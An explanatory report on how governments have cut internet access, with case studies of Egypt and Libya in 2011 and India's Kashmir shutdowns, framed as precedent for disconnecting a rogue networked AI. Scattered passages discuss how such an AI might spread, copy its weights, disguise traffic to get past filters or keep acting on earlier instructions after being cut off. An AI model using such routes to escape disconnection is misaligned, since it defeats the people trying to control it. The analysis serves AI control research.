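# National internet shutdowns as precedent for disconnecting networked AI

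## How a state disconnects a country, and why AI enters the question

In an internet shutdown, an authority orders internet access cut or severely restricted for a population or area. Governments have shut down the internet in whole countries, provinces and single towns, most often during wars, protests, elections and school exams. When a country disconnects, it leaves traces in networks all over the world, so researchers have timed many of these cuts to within a few minutes. Their record bears on the newer question of whether a government could cut off a dangerous AI system that depended on networks.

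A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Running it takes electricity but no internet connection. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It might use the internet to reach more computers, copy its weights elsewhere or interact with people, so disconnection is an obvious thing to try. The research organisation RAND has studied the extreme case, a worldwide internet shutdown.

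Past shutdowns targeted people, who differ from software in important ways, but the same four tests apply to disconnecting AI. Speed is the time from the order to the loss of connection. Completeness is how little still works afterwards. The connections that survive, because they were exempted, overlooked or routed another way, are called residual connectivity. Damage includes lost business and harm to people who needed the network. Workarounds are the ways users get back online despite the cut. Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. A government can reduce the damage by putting banks and hospitals on an allowlist, a list of users, addresses or services that stay reachable while it blocks everything else, but every entry makes the cut less complete.

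### How traffic crosses a border

A household or a phone reaches the internet through a provider. The provider's network is normally an autonomous system, meaning a network under one organisation's control that exchanges traffic with other networks. Universities and large companies often run autonomous systems too. Each autonomous system holds blocks of internet addresses and announces them to neighbouring networks. A block announced as one unit is called a prefix. In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues give the example of 132.239.0.0/17, which covers the 32,768 addresses from 132.239.0.0 to 132.239.127.255. A whole country may have fairly few addresses. Libya had about 300,000 registered in early 2011, roughly nine times as many as that one prefix.

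The announcements travel by BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol. A router at the edge of one network sends its neighbours a list of the prefixes it can reach. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the list on, until routers on other continents have an entry for each prefix showing the next network along the way. Dainotti and colleagues distinguish this process, called routing, from forwarding, in which routers use those entries to send each packet to the next router. A government can interfere with either one, and the effects look different from outside.

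Traffic to a foreign address passes through an international gateway, a point where a country's networks connect to foreign ones. In some countries one state company runs the gateway, and a single instruction to it can affect nearly everyone. In others, many private networks have their own foreign links. Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues (2023), in *Destination Unreachable*, compared national shutdowns with accidental outages and found that shutdowns were more common where state-owned providers held a larger share of the country's addresses. Accidental outages showed no such pattern. State ownership seems to give a government the means to shut down the internet, although a state that owns its networks may also be more willing to do so.

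Disconnecting one country can disrupt internet service in another that connects through it. The Central African Republic gets internet service from submarine cables by way of Cameroon. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* that it lost service for about fifteen hours in October 2025, during a disruption in Cameroon that they count as a shutdown.

Fixed and mobile networks share long-distance cables, but a fixed network reaches the user through a wire into the building, and a mobile network through a radio link to a mast. An authority can cut either one and leave the other running. During Afghanistan's shutdown in autumn 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found that two mobile providers were still available for part of an afternoon, until the whole country went offline just after 17:00 local time.

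### The ways to cut

In many shutdowns, the government orders internet providers to stop service and leaves the engineering to them. This requires little of the government, but it depends on the providers obeying and carrying out the order in the same way. Björksten (2022), in *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, notes that when each provider implements a blocking order on its own equipment, some block more than others. He adds that a government may not trust a foreign-owned carrier to obey at all, and may prefer to have a local power company cut the carrier's electricity.

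A provider that obeys a shutdown order can withdraw its routes. It stops announcing its prefixes, its neighbours delete the corresponding entries and pass the withdrawal on, and soon routers elsewhere have no path to those addresses. In a variant called null routing, operators set key routers to drop all traffic to or from a list of autonomous systems. During an attempted coup in Gabon in January 2019, about 75% of the country's address space disappeared from the routing tables, in a shutdown that lasted 28 hours. Björksten considers routing changes relatively simple and, for a whole country, highly effective. Users have almost no way around them unless they have already set up a separate connection, such as a satellite link.

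A routing change takes time to spread from network to network, and so does its reversal. Many routing protocols also find another path automatically when one fails, so withdrawing routes works better for disconnecting a whole country than a single town. Mistakes can also spread abroad. In 2008 Pakistan's state-owned telecom company changed its routes to block YouTube at home, but the change spread through its upstream providers to the rest of the internet, and YouTube was down worldwide for hours.

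With packet filtering, a router or firewall discards traffic that matches a rule instead of forwarding it, though the routes may still be announced as usual. Ordinary filters check the labels on the traffic, such as source and destination address or domain name. Deep packet inspection also examines the contents, and China uses it to break off connections that do not follow an approved protocol. Filtering makes a selective shutdown possible, since the operator can drop everything except traffic on an allowlist. It also takes the most work to prepare of any method. At national scale it requires specialised equipment, continual maintenance and help from the vendor, and inspecting contents slows all the traffic that passes through.

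The less a filter lets through, the harder it is to get around. A virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, is usually enough to get around a filter that blocks only certain sites. If the filter uses an allowlist of protocols, Björksten thinks the most likely approach is to disguise forbidden traffic as a permitted kind. This takes skill for a person to do, but it would presumably be less of an obstacle to a capable AI system.

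Throttling slows traffic until ordinary services become useless. Governments can deny it afterwards because outsiders struggle to tell it from a bad network. It also lets a few urgent messages through, but this is a serious defect when the aim is to isolate software, because a slow connection can still carry short commands and, given enough time, large files.

The remaining methods act on equipment. An operator can switch off mobile masts in one district. Access Now, the digital rights organisation that published Björksten's guide, heard from people it was helping that this happened around polling stations in Malaysian Borneo in 2013. Radio jamming, which drowns a frequency band in noise, has a similar local effect and also works against satellite links. Cutting a cable or the power is cruder still. During Malawi's vote count in May 2019, several providers lost their connections after somebody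 cut the fibre with an axe. Physical cuts take effect at once and need no cooperation from the carrier, and a severed cable carries no traffic until a crew repairs it. But as Dainotti and colleagues observe, somebody usually has to go to the equipment, which may be spread over a wide area.

Cutting both power and cables may still fail to disconnect a well-equipped target. Thai authorities twice ordered internet, telephone and electricity cuts to places just across the border in Myanmar to disable cybercrime compounds there. Rosson and Anthonio report that the compounds kept running on their own generators and Starlink satellite terminals, and sold electricity to their neighbours at a steep markup. The cuts mainly affected bystanders. This case is a closer parallel to disconnecting AI than most shutdowns, because it targeted particular operations that had money and a strong motive to stay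 connected. Most shutdowns hit a general population to suppress what some of its members are doing.

### How outsiders measure a shutdown

Much of the public evidence comes from Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a project now based at Georgia Tech. Bischof and colleagues describe its three main signals. The first comes from route monitors, which collect BGP announcements from networks around the world. Every five minutes, IODA counts how many blocks of 256 addresses are visible for each country. Routing is normally very steady, so IODA raises an alert if the count falls below 99% of the previous day's median. The second signal comes from active probing. IODA sends small test packets to about 4.2 million address blocks at least once every ten minutes and raises an alert when the number that respond drops to 80% of the past week's median. The third comes from a network telescope,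 a large range of unused addresses that receives stray traffic, much of it from infected computers. When a country goes offline, this traffic stops arriving from it. The telescope count fluctuates so much that IODA raises an alert only when it falls below a quarter of its weekly median.

Companies such as Cloudflare provide a fourth kind of evidence, the volume of traffic they handle from each country. During Tanzania's election shutdown in October 2025, Cloudflare recorded traffic more than 90% lower than the week before, and the disruption lasted about 26 hours.

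Any one of these measurements can mislead on its own. Packet filtering may leave routes in place, so a route monitor can show a normal network when people in the country cannot load a page. Dainotti and colleagues compared routing data with probes and stray traffic, and found what they believe were trials of firewall blocking in Libya in 2011, before the government withdrew routes. Traffic volume has the opposite weakness, because it also falls for reasons other than a shutdown. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) compares the Tanzanian shutdown with a power failure in the same country in June 2026 and finds the two nearly identical in Cloudflare's data.

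In the study by Bischof and colleagues, 94.5% of shutdowns showed up in all three IODA signals, against 55.3% of accidental outages. This gap partly reflects how the events were selected, which limits its use as a test for intent. An event generally had to be visible in two signals, or in one with outside confirmation, so quiet, partial cuts would often have been left out. To establish a cause, researchers still need official orders, news reports or people on the spot. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) mentions a disruption during protests in Kenya in 2024 that providers blamed on undersea cables but that is still suspected of being deliberate.

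Mobile networks are especially hard to measure from outside a country because operators put many phones behind a few shared public addresses. Bischof and colleagues left regional shutdowns out of their study partly for this reason. Of the regional shutdowns on Access Now's list, 85% were in India, and 72% of those affected only mobile networks. Satellite users can also be hard to assign to a country, because their addresses may belong to a foreign provider. Measurements of how complete a shutdown is therefore show what a country lost better than they show the few connections it kept.

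### How many, and for how long

According to Rosson and Anthonio, Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. Myanmar and India together accounted for just over half the total.

The figure includes 94 blocks of particular platforms, such as the 14-hour suspension of TikTok in the United States, during which the rest of the American internet kept working. Including these blocks overstates how often people lose their connection. The figure can also understate it, because Access Now may count a series of nightly cuts as a single event.

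Most shutdowns last a day or less. In the Internet Society's data for 2019 to 2025, which cover 61 countries, the share was 70.8% for all shutdowns and 83.1% for national ones, the longest of which lasted 102 days. One reason is that governments increasingly cut access to prevent cheating in exams, which they did 17 times in 2019 and 85 times in 2024. Ohlsen counts ten of these cuts in Sudan in April 2026 alone, each about three and a half hours long and at the same time of day. Governments evidently choose these durations to fit the occasion, so a short shutdown doesn't show that they couldn't have sustained a longer one. Regional shutdowns have lasted more than 550 days in Jammu and Kashmir and about 819 days in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

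The most detailed figures on timing come from Bischof and colleagues' study of 182 national shutdowns that IODA recorded between January 2018 and August 2021. The median shutdown lasted 5.5 hours, compared with 2 hours for an accidental outage. Nearly three quarters began exactly on the hour, local time, and 72.1% began between midnight and six in the morning. Two thirds started exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one. A national shutdown was about 9 times as likely on a day with a protest as on a day without one, 16 times as likely on an election day, and almost 300 times as likely on the day of a coup, though the last figure is based on seven coups.

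These numbers are somewhat less typical than they appear. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq supplied 143 of the 182 events, so the median largely describes night-time curfews and exam mornings in three countries. Shutdowns that begin exactly on the hour were also scheduled, with technicians ready and the method chosen in advance. A government responding to a rogue AI might have none of that preparation. IODA's records begin when connections start to fail, so they omit the time officials spent deciding, issuing orders and getting providers to comply. Individual cases in which investigators have reconstructed the sequence network by network are better evidence of the speed of an emergency shutdown.

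## Egypt, 2011: most routes withdrawn in twenty minutes

Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. The government blocked Twitter that day and Facebook the next. In the first hour of Friday 28 January, with a much larger demonstration expected, it cut almost the whole country off from the internet. The OpenNet Initiative's *Egypt's Internet Blackout* (2011) notes that Nepal had severed all its international connections in February 2005 and Burma had shut down its internet in September 2007. Egypt was a far bigger case, with some 23 million internet users, and it shows how fast a government can act in an emergency.

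Egypt's network was fairly easy to cut. *Egypt Leaders Found ‘Off’ Switch for Internet* (Glanz and Markoff, 2011) reports that state-owned Telecom Egypt owned virtually all the fibre-optic cable and leased capacity to other providers. Most of the submarine cables, perhaps all, led back to one building in Cairo, the Ramses exchange, where Egyptian providers also exchanged traffic with each other. About fifty autonomous systems announced Egyptian prefixes, but four of them accounted for more than four fifths of those prefixes, according to figures the monitoring service BGPmon published on CircleID.

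### The night of 27 January

At 20:00 GMT on 27 January, 2,928 Egyptian prefixes were visible in the world's routing tables. Dainotti and colleagues date the first noticeable loss to 20:24, when 15 prefixes from a single provider disappeared. Over the next two hours the losses grew to 236. It isn't clear whether these early losses were part of the shutdown, and the researchers don't settle on a first event. The steep drop began at 22:12:26, just after midnight in Cairo. About 2,500 prefixes disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 were left, 6% of the 20:00 count.

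Other measurements match this timing. Stray traffic from Egypt to the network telescope fell abruptly at about 22:32. Labovitz (2011) told fellow network engineers in *Connectivity status for Egypt* that Egyptian traffic across a large number of providers had dropped to "a handful of megabits", which is less than many households use today.

Counts of the withdrawn routes vary. In *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, Cowie (2011) counted about 3,500 for Renesys, a company that monitored routing worldwide. BGPmon counted 2,903 Egyptian prefixes before the cut and 327 a few hours after it. Each group had to decide which prefixes were Egyptian, and none could do so perfectly. RIPE NCC warns in *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* that its list of 3,089 prefixes may include some that weren't Egyptian and omit some that were. The share of routes lost, around nine tenths, is more reliable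 than any single count.

Twenty minutes is also a fair measure of how long the providers took to act, because Dainotti and colleagues dated each prefix's withdrawal by the earliest lasting one that any monitor recorded. This should remove most of the delay in the data, which occurs because withdrawals take time to spread and routers sometimes batch messages before sending them.

The routes returned about as quickly. The first large group of prefixes reappeared at 09:29:31 GMT on 2 February, and more than 2,500 were back by 09:56:11. Egypt had been offline for about five days and eleven hours. Providers could hardly have restored service so fast if the cut had damaged their equipment or erased their configurations.

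### Phone calls or a breaker

Egyptian providers' licences required them to shut down if the government told them to. An anonymous industry source told Glanz and Markoff that even the major providers got less than an hour's notice. This is thin evidence, but routing data can't show when the companies were warned. If the source is right, most of the country's routes were gone less than an hour and a half after the first warning to the companies. That doesn't include the time officials spent deciding.

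According to two of Glanz and Markoff's sources, Vodafone was extremely reluctant to comply until officials threatened to cut it off through Telecom Egypt's infrastructure, which would take much longer to reverse. Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011) reproduces a Vodafone statement about its mobile network that is consistent with this. The company said that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, that service would then have taken much longer to restore, and that it had no legal option but to comply. But that May, an Egyptian court found that Vodafone and two other operators had violated the constitution by obeying without a proper warrant, according to the Benton Institute's *Egypt* (2011).

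Observers never agreed on how the cut was carried out. Renesys saw Telecom Egypt go first and four other large providers follow, on average about three minutes apart. Cowie took this as a sign that officials had telephoned the companies one by one, since an automatic system would have taken them all down together. In Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?*, he said a manager would tell the engineers to turn the network off, they would log into the routers and change one or two lines of configuration, and it would be gone thirty seconds later. In Robertson's (2011) *The day part of the Internet died*, Labovitz also said he thought phoning about half a dozen people would have been enough.

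Bill Woodcock, research director of Packet Clearing House and a specialist in internet exchange points, gave a different account to a US Department of Homeland Security council in February 2011. According to his presentation, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in part from *Wired*, somebody threw a breaker at the Ramses exchange at 00:28 Cairo time and the number of Egyptian prefixes fell from 3,500 to 300. Phone calls and "arm-twisting" removed the rest. Woodcock credited the communications ministry with choosing this method because it was easy to undo and left no spyware on the networks. Glanz and Markoff also described two stages, in which technicians closed the international gateways and officials separately ordered the companies to shut down. Their sources still disagreed about whether the technicians had cut the power or changed the routing.

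The timing partly supports both accounts. BGPmon found that the routes to a government website and a newspaper's site disappeared at 22:28 GMT, the time Woodcock gives for the breaker tripping. But the steep drop in Dainotti and colleagues' data had begun sixteen minutes earlier, so a breaker thrown at 22:28 can't explain all of it. The three-minute gaps are not conclusive either, because routers' clocks differ and messages arrive late. Dainotti and colleagues plotted the withdrawals by provider but warned against inferring the order of the underlying decisions.

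HuffPost's *Data Casts Doubt on Glanz and Markoff's Egypt Kill Switch Theory* offers another objection to a central switch. Noor, a small provider that leased capacity from larger ones, stayed online for days, which should have been impossible if the leased lines were dead. This is evidence against a switch that cut everything, but Woodcock never described such a switch. In his account, some 300 prefixes survived. Some Egyptian networks could apparently still send traffic abroad after their routes were withdrawn, which is stronger evidence. A router with no power can't forward traffic, so these networks at least had probably lost only their routes.

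Engineers at the providers probably caused most of the loss, and a breaker thrown at Ramses may have caused the rest. The dispute was still open in 2015, when the law review note *Not Like an Egyptian* cited both versions. In either version, the government needed only a few people to cooperate and had a cruder method available if they refused.

### What stayed up

The extent of the withdrawals varied by provider. In BGPmon's figures, Link, one of the two largest, went from 774 prefixes to none, while Telecom Egypt kept 20 of 775 and Etisalat 113 of 676. All 83 of Noor's prefixes stayed up for almost four days, then disappeared at 20:46:48 GMT on 31 January.

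Noor's customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank, so many observers guessed that the government had spared it deliberately. Cowie considered this possible, but he also thought that Noor might have received the call and ignored it. He attributed the survival of the stock exchange's website to good planning by the exchange's staff, since only one of the site's four addresses was at Noor. In Woodcock's timeline, the intelligence service worked through the providers that the first cut had missed and reached Noor on the fourth day. Noor's eventual disconnection suggests an overlooked or disobedient provider somewhat more than an exempt one, because the banks presumably still needed the internet on 31 January.

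The government kept cutting more routes throughout the shutdown. Late on 31 January, Thomas (2011) reported in *Connectivity status for Egypt* that the number of remaining prefixes had fallen from about 204 to 98, and Noor's 83 would account for most of the difference. The shutdown removed about 2,500 prefixes in the first twenty minutes and perhaps a couple of hundred more over the next four days, but the count never reached zero.

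Part of the remaining connectivity belonged to the state's own provider. A small set of its prefixes stayed visible, including some it had not announced in previous months. Several were reachable through two international carriers, either because those carriers already served them or because traffic had shifted to the surviving paths. On 1 February, Dainotti and colleagues sent test packets from Italy's academic network and got replies from at least three of these prefixes, but they don't know who was using them.

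The shutdown also missed IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, which few networks used at the time. Egypt had one large IPv6 prefix in the routing tables, announced by an international carrier, and 21 smaller ones within it. All of them stayed up. Twenty of them came from a provider that had withdrawn all its prefixes in the older IPv4 format. Dainotti and colleagues think an oversight is more likely than deliberate disobedience. Few people could have used these connections, so they probably mattered little to the protests, but they show how literally a company may carry out an order it receives at midnight with less than an hour's warning.

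Some networks could still send data but not receive it. Withdrawing a prefix removes other networks' routes to it, but the routers inside may still have routes out. A computer in such a network can send a packet to Germany, and the packet may well arrive, but the reply has no route back. Almost everything people do online needs replies, so for a user this is the same as having no connection, but some software can still use a connection that only sends.

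### What infected computers did during the cut

The largest share of the stray traffic that the network telescope received from Egypt appeared to come from the Conficker worm, which had been spreading among Windows computers since November 2008. Each infected machine tried random addresses to find other machines to infect, without waiting for instructions. The telescope covered 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses, so it caught a steady sample of these attempts.

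Conficker-like traffic from Egypt dropped when the routes were withdrawn but never stopped. Dainotti and colleagues explain that some prefixes were still up and that some of the unreachable networks could still send packets. Conficker can keep scanning for new victims without receiving replies, though it needs a reply to infect one.

On 31 January, while Egypt was still offline, a botnet, a group of infected computers that take commands from a controller, began a large coordinated scan of the internet. Thousands of its machines around the world probed for a particular service. After Egypt's routes returned on 2 February, this type of traffic from the country rose far above its level before the shutdown. The scan was still running, and Egyptian machines had evidently joined it. The researchers concluded that these machines had lost contact with their controller during the shutdown and received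 their commands once they were back online.

The researchers measured the number, type and apparent origin of the packets, and when routes disappeared and returned. Their explanation is an inference, because nobody watched the botnet's command channel from inside Egypt. They identified Conficker by packet size and destination port, and acknowledge that they can't be certain every such packet came from the worm. Some of the botnet's machines may also have been switched off, or in networks that could neither receive nor send traffic. Still, worm traffic was leaving the country throughout, so a general loss of outbound connections would not explain the botnet's absence, and the timing of its return fits the researchers' explanation well.

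They also state that scanning controlled by a botnet cannot work without two-way connections. This seems too strong as a general rule. The Egyptian machines missed an order that went out during the shutdown. If it had reached them a week earlier, those in networks that could still send traffic might have kept scanning without their controller. The cut interrupted the delivery of new instructions, but not necessarily the ability to carry out earlier ones. That distinction would also matter for an AI system that can work without new instructions.

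### How people got round it

Landlines kept working in most of the country, so the simplest workaround was dial-up. Internet providers and activists abroad offered numbers that anybody with a modem and a telephone line could call to get online through a foreign network. The connection travelled as an ordinary international phone call and needed none of the withdrawn routes. Dial-up was slow, carrying at most about 56 kilobits per second, enough for text and small pictures. Each caller also tied up one of the provider's modems, so a provider with a hundred modems could serve only a hundred Egyptians at a time.

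Other people used the telephone to get news out without going online. Dunn, who lived in Egypt during the uprising, describes in *Unplugging a Nation* (2011) how Twitter users called friends abroad and had them tweet on their behalf. Google then launched Speak2Tweet, which turned voice messages left on a telephone number into tweets. Satellite television channels read the number out and showed tweets on air, so a message could leave Egypt by landline and return by satellite to any household with a dish. A few callers could reach a very large audience this way, but the audience could not reply.

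Noor was the best workaround while it lasted because it offered ordinary internet access. Journalists used its home connections, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Watching Egypt disappear from the Internet*. But Noor had under 3% of Egypt's prefixes and could have replaced only a small part of the lost service.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people used these methods. Dial-up and Noor together can't have reached more than a small minority of Egypt's internet users, so the typical user had no access. Dunn puts the country's Twitter users at only 12,000.

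Satellite equipment gave a few people a full connection. Ahmed ElShabrawy ran an internet company with 2,000 subscribers in Mansoura, about 60 miles from Cairo. He saw that the domestic fibre was still open and that he could link servers directly and run an older chat system over it, but he had no copy of the software because he had always assumed he could download it when he needed it. So he had a driver bring $7,000 worth of satellite equipment from Cairo through streets full of looters. By Monday evening, more than three days into the shutdown, he was back online. His satellite link worked, but security officials were asking what he was doing, and he was too afraid to connect his subscribers.

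The protests gained momentum despite the shutdown. The government had also suspended mobile calls for about a day and text messages for more than a week, which Dunn thinks certainly made coordination harder. But a reporter in Cairo wrote on 29 January, in Index on Censorship's *Egypt's Twitter-less revolution* (2011), that the restrictions had done very little to hinder the protesters. The restrictions may even have helped them. Michael Nelson of Georgetown University argued in PBS NewsHour's *How Did Egypt's Government Halt Internet Access?* that many people who had been debating online got angry and went out into the streets instead. Mubarak resigned on 11 February. The OECD estimated that the shutdown had cost the telecoms sector at least $90 million.

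This evidence doesn't prove that shutdowns can't suppress a protest, because nobody knows how large the crowds would have been with the internet on. Cowie expected some governments to conclude that the method had worked but that Mubarak had used it too late. But the people in Tahrir Square could already find each other without a network, and they stayed after the government cut it.

### Libya, three weeks later

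Protests spread to Libya in mid-February, and Muammar Gaddafi's government had an even simpler network to cut. Libya's two submarine cables both landed in Tripoli, and a single state-owned autonomous system announced 12 of the country's 13 prefixes. On the evening of 18 February, in the apparent firewall trial mentioned earlier, stray traffic from Libya stopped for about an hour and a half while every route stayed up. Later that night the state provider withdrew all 12 of its prefixes within a few minutes, and Libya was offline until eight the next morning.

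The following night it withdrew them again, but restored them after about an hour. Traffic didn't recover until morning, though reports at the time treated the whole outage as a route withdrawal. Dainotti and colleagues infer that engineers used the hour to set up packet filtering and restored the routes once it was in place. The third cut began on 3 March and lasted nearly four days, though all the routes stayed announced. A little traffic from a few small networks still got out, which suggests that the government, after disconnecting nearly everyone two weeks earlier, was now choosing whom to leave connected.

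One satellite provider served customers in Libya from abroad, outside the state company's control, and its routes never changed. Its Libyan traffic still collapsed on each of the first two nights, at the same times as the state provider's. Dainotti and colleagues think the government probably jammed the signal, as news reports said it was doing to satellite television and mobile phones, but they did not measure the radio signal directly. A small amount of traffic from the satellite customers still reached the telescope, mostly during the second night.

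## India: frequent regional shutdowns by legal order

India's central and state governments often order private telecom companies such as Airtel, Reliance Jio and Vodafone Idea to suspend service in a district or part of a city, usually for hours or days. In the Internet Society's data for 2019 to 2025, India had more than twice as many shutdowns as Iraq, which came second, and nearly all of India's were regional. Egypt's government, by contrast, disconnected almost the whole country once, in a crisis, and had to threaten at least one operator.

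Access Now counted 65 internet shutdowns in India in 2025, the latest full year available (Aryan, 2026, *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally*). Myanmar had 95 and, as The Wire notes, ranked above India for the second year running. The two countries accounted for more than four fifths of the 195 shutdowns that Access Now's *One region, half the world’s shutdowns* (2026) gives for the Asia-Pacific region. There is no full count for 2026 yet, but SFLC.in, a legal services organisation that tracks Indian shutdowns, posted ten notices between 30 May and 24 July. One shutdown accompanied a demolition drive in Faridabad, and four of the notices concerned Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi. SFLC.in counts each order once in its state totals even if it covers several districts, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people lost service.

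### How an order reaches the operators

According to the Supreme Court of India's *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), officials shut down the internet until 2017 under Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power that lets a magistrate give orders in urgent cases of expected danger. In August 2017, the central government's Department of Telecommunications issued the *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*, which reserved the decision for more senior officials.

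Under these rules, the home secretary of the central government or of a state must sign the order. The home secretary is the civil servant who runs the home department. If there is no time for that, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank may sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. A police officer of at least superintendent rank then sends the order to the companies, in writing or by secure electronic message. Every company must already have appointed "nodal officers" for each service area or state to receive and act on these orders. No judge takes part, and the rules set no deadline for companies to cut the service.

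A committee of three senior officials reviews the order after it is issued. The committee receives a copy by the next working day and has five working days to meet and record whether the order was lawful. In a state, the members are the chief secretary, the law secretary and one secretary other than the home secretary, all of whom work for the government that issued the order.

The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* replaced the 2017 rules in November 2024 but kept nearly the same process for issuing and reviewing orders. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* had found the draft similar to the older rules. Officials must now publish each order, define the area and type of service it covers, and limit it to fifteen days. The review committee can also set an order aside, whereas the 2017 rules only told it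 to record its findings. But the new rules don't stop the home secretary from signing a new order when the old one expires. The committee also has five days to meet, so a one-day shutdown can end before it reviews the order.

The procedure is fast mainly because the people who carry it out are already in place. A nodal officer knows who sends the orders and what the law requires, and has often carried one out before. In Kashmir, the procedure was sometimes even less formal. *Kashmir's Internet Siege* (2020), by the Jammu Kashmir Coalition of Civil Society, describes police there giving oral or single-line written directives in the years before 2020.

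The speed of a shutdown in minutes is harder to establish, because an order's start time doesn't show when phones lost service. The routine probably saves the most time before the cut begins, while officials decide, draft the order and find someone at each company to carry it out.

### Why mobile data is usually enough

Most Indian orders suspend mobile data and leave fixed lines running, as Bischof and colleagues' figures showed. In a typical case from the Internet Society's records, security forces killed two suspected militants in Kashmir's Pulwama district in June 2019, and the authorities then suspended mobile internet in the area for 19 hours.

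Suspending only mobile data spares offices and institutions with fixed lines but disconnects nearly everyone else. The regulator's 2019 figures, which the Jammu Kashmir Coalition cites, show 6.60 million internet subscribers in Jammu and Kashmir, of whom 6.49 million (98%) used wireless connections.

The usual order cuts mobile service, so it would take the neighbourhood around a data centre offline but leave an AI system's servers connected by fibre. The rules cover any class of telecom service, so an order could also cut fixed lines. But operators have had far less practice with those, so the speed of mobile shutdowns is weak evidence of how quickly they could disconnect a data centre.

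### Jammu and Kashmir from August 2019

India's longest shutdown began in Jammu and Kashmir, a region that India and Pakistan both claim and where an armed insurgency has lasted for three decades. At about nine o'clock on the evening of 4 August 2019, according to the Jammu Kashmir Coalition, the government suspended all phone lines and the internet. The next day the central government ended the region's semi-autonomous status. Cable television was also off, so most residents couldn't watch the parliamentary debate about the change.

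This was a planned operation. In the preceding days, officials had told tourists and pilgrims to leave, and large numbers of troops had moved in. The operators were also used to such orders, as the region had 226 shutdowns between 2012 and August 2020 by the Coalition's count. The evening of 4 August shows that a government can cut fixed lines, mobiles and telephones together across a region if it has time to prepare. It is weaker evidence of what a government could do in an emergency that nobody expected.

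Sources disagree about how far the shutdown reached beyond the Kashmir valley. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court of India that it had never restricted the internet in Jammu or Ladakh, the other two parts of the state. But SFLC.in lists a 145-day shutdown in Kargil, which is in Ladakh. The government's own orders of January 2020 also granted limited mobile data to districts in Jammu, which suggests they had lost it. The lawyer's claim seems to be wrong, at least for mobile service.

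The legal procedure was hard to check. The state at first refused to show its orders, claiming privilege. It later produced samples and said it had difficulty producing all the orders because officials were withdrawing and changing so many from day to day. Eight communications orders reached the court. Police inspectors general issued four, each for his own zone, and the home department later confirmed them in the other four.

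### The ruling of January 2020

Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, took the government to court after she was unable to publish the paper's Srinagar edition. The judges ruled on 10 January 2020, five months into the shutdown. They held that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet, but left open whether access itself is a fundamental right, because nobody had argued the point. They also held that indefinite suspensions were unlawful under the 2017 rules. Officials had to publish their orders and restrict no more than necessary, and the review committee had to reconsider each continuing shutdown within seven working days of its last review.

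The judges told the government to review its shutdown orders at once and to consider restoring access to government websites, hospital services, basic online banking and other essential services. They did not order it to reconnect Kashmir.

The judges were also sceptical of the government's claim that it lacked the technology to block some parts of the internet while allowing others. The government said that an attempt to ban only certain sites in 2017 had failed. The judges replied that accepting this argument would let a government justify a total block every time. Four days after the ruling, the home department ordered selective access.

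Service returned in stages. These dates come from the Internet Society, SFLC.in, and a list of government orders in the Supreme Court of India's *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020). The sizes of the first two allowlists come from an analysis by Lakshané and Waghre.

| Date | What residents could use |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2019 | The first landline telephones |
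| 14 October 2019 | Postpaid mobile phones, without internet |
| 14 January 2020 | Fixed internet lines for hospitals and other essential institutions in Kashmir; 2G mobile data in five Jammu districts, for allowlisted sites only |
| 18 January 2020 | Fixed lines for software companies; 2G in the rest of Jammu and two Kashmir districts; an allowlist of 153 entries |
| 24 January 2020 | 2G in every district; 301 entries |
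| 24 February 2020 | 1,674 entries |
| 4 March 2020 | All websites, with mobile data still at 2G speed |
| 5 February 2021 | 4G throughout the region |

Access did not always follow the official stages. Global Voices (2020) reports that some hotels, businesses and government offices had been back online since October 2019 under certain conditions. On the day the government extended 2G to every district, it also cut the service because of security concerns about Republic Day, then restored it soon afterwards. The Internet Society counts 213 days with no internet, up to 4 March 2020, but some residents had partial access for the last seven weeks of that period.

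Prepaid customers got mobile data only after the company verified their identity. Fixed lines came back with "MAC binding", which means a line works only with a device whose hardware address the provider has registered. The 2G limit was about 250 kilobits per second, too slow for many websites to work properly, but a connection running at that speed all day still carries about 2.7 gigabytes.

When the pandemic came, petitioners asked the Supreme Court to restore 4G for doctors and for pupils studying at home. In May 2020 the judges noted that the orders gave no reason why every district needed the restriction, but they left it in place. They referred the matter to a special committee chaired by the central government's home secretary. Two districts, Ganderbal and Udhampur, got 4G back before the rest. The general restriction lasted almost thirteen months after the Bhasin ruling, so frequent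 review seems to have done little to shorten it.

It is also unclear what the shutdown achieved. The government told the court that there had been about 108 terrorist incidents between 5 August 2019 and 25 April 2020, and argued that this justified keeping the limits. The petitioners said that such incidents had become rarer since the internet came to the region. Neither claim shows how much violence there would have been with normal service.

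### The allowlist and the ways round it

The government left the filtering to internet providers. Its order, as quoted by The Wire, told them to install "necessary firewalls" and allow only approved sites, with no social media. In *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, Lakshané and Waghre (2020) examined the 301 entries on the 24 January list to see what an ordinary resident could use. They found only 126 usable to some degree, according to Medianama's *Even the 301 whitelisted sites in Jammu and Kashmir* (2020). A likely reason is that a modern web page loads much of its content from other addresses, which also have to be on the list.

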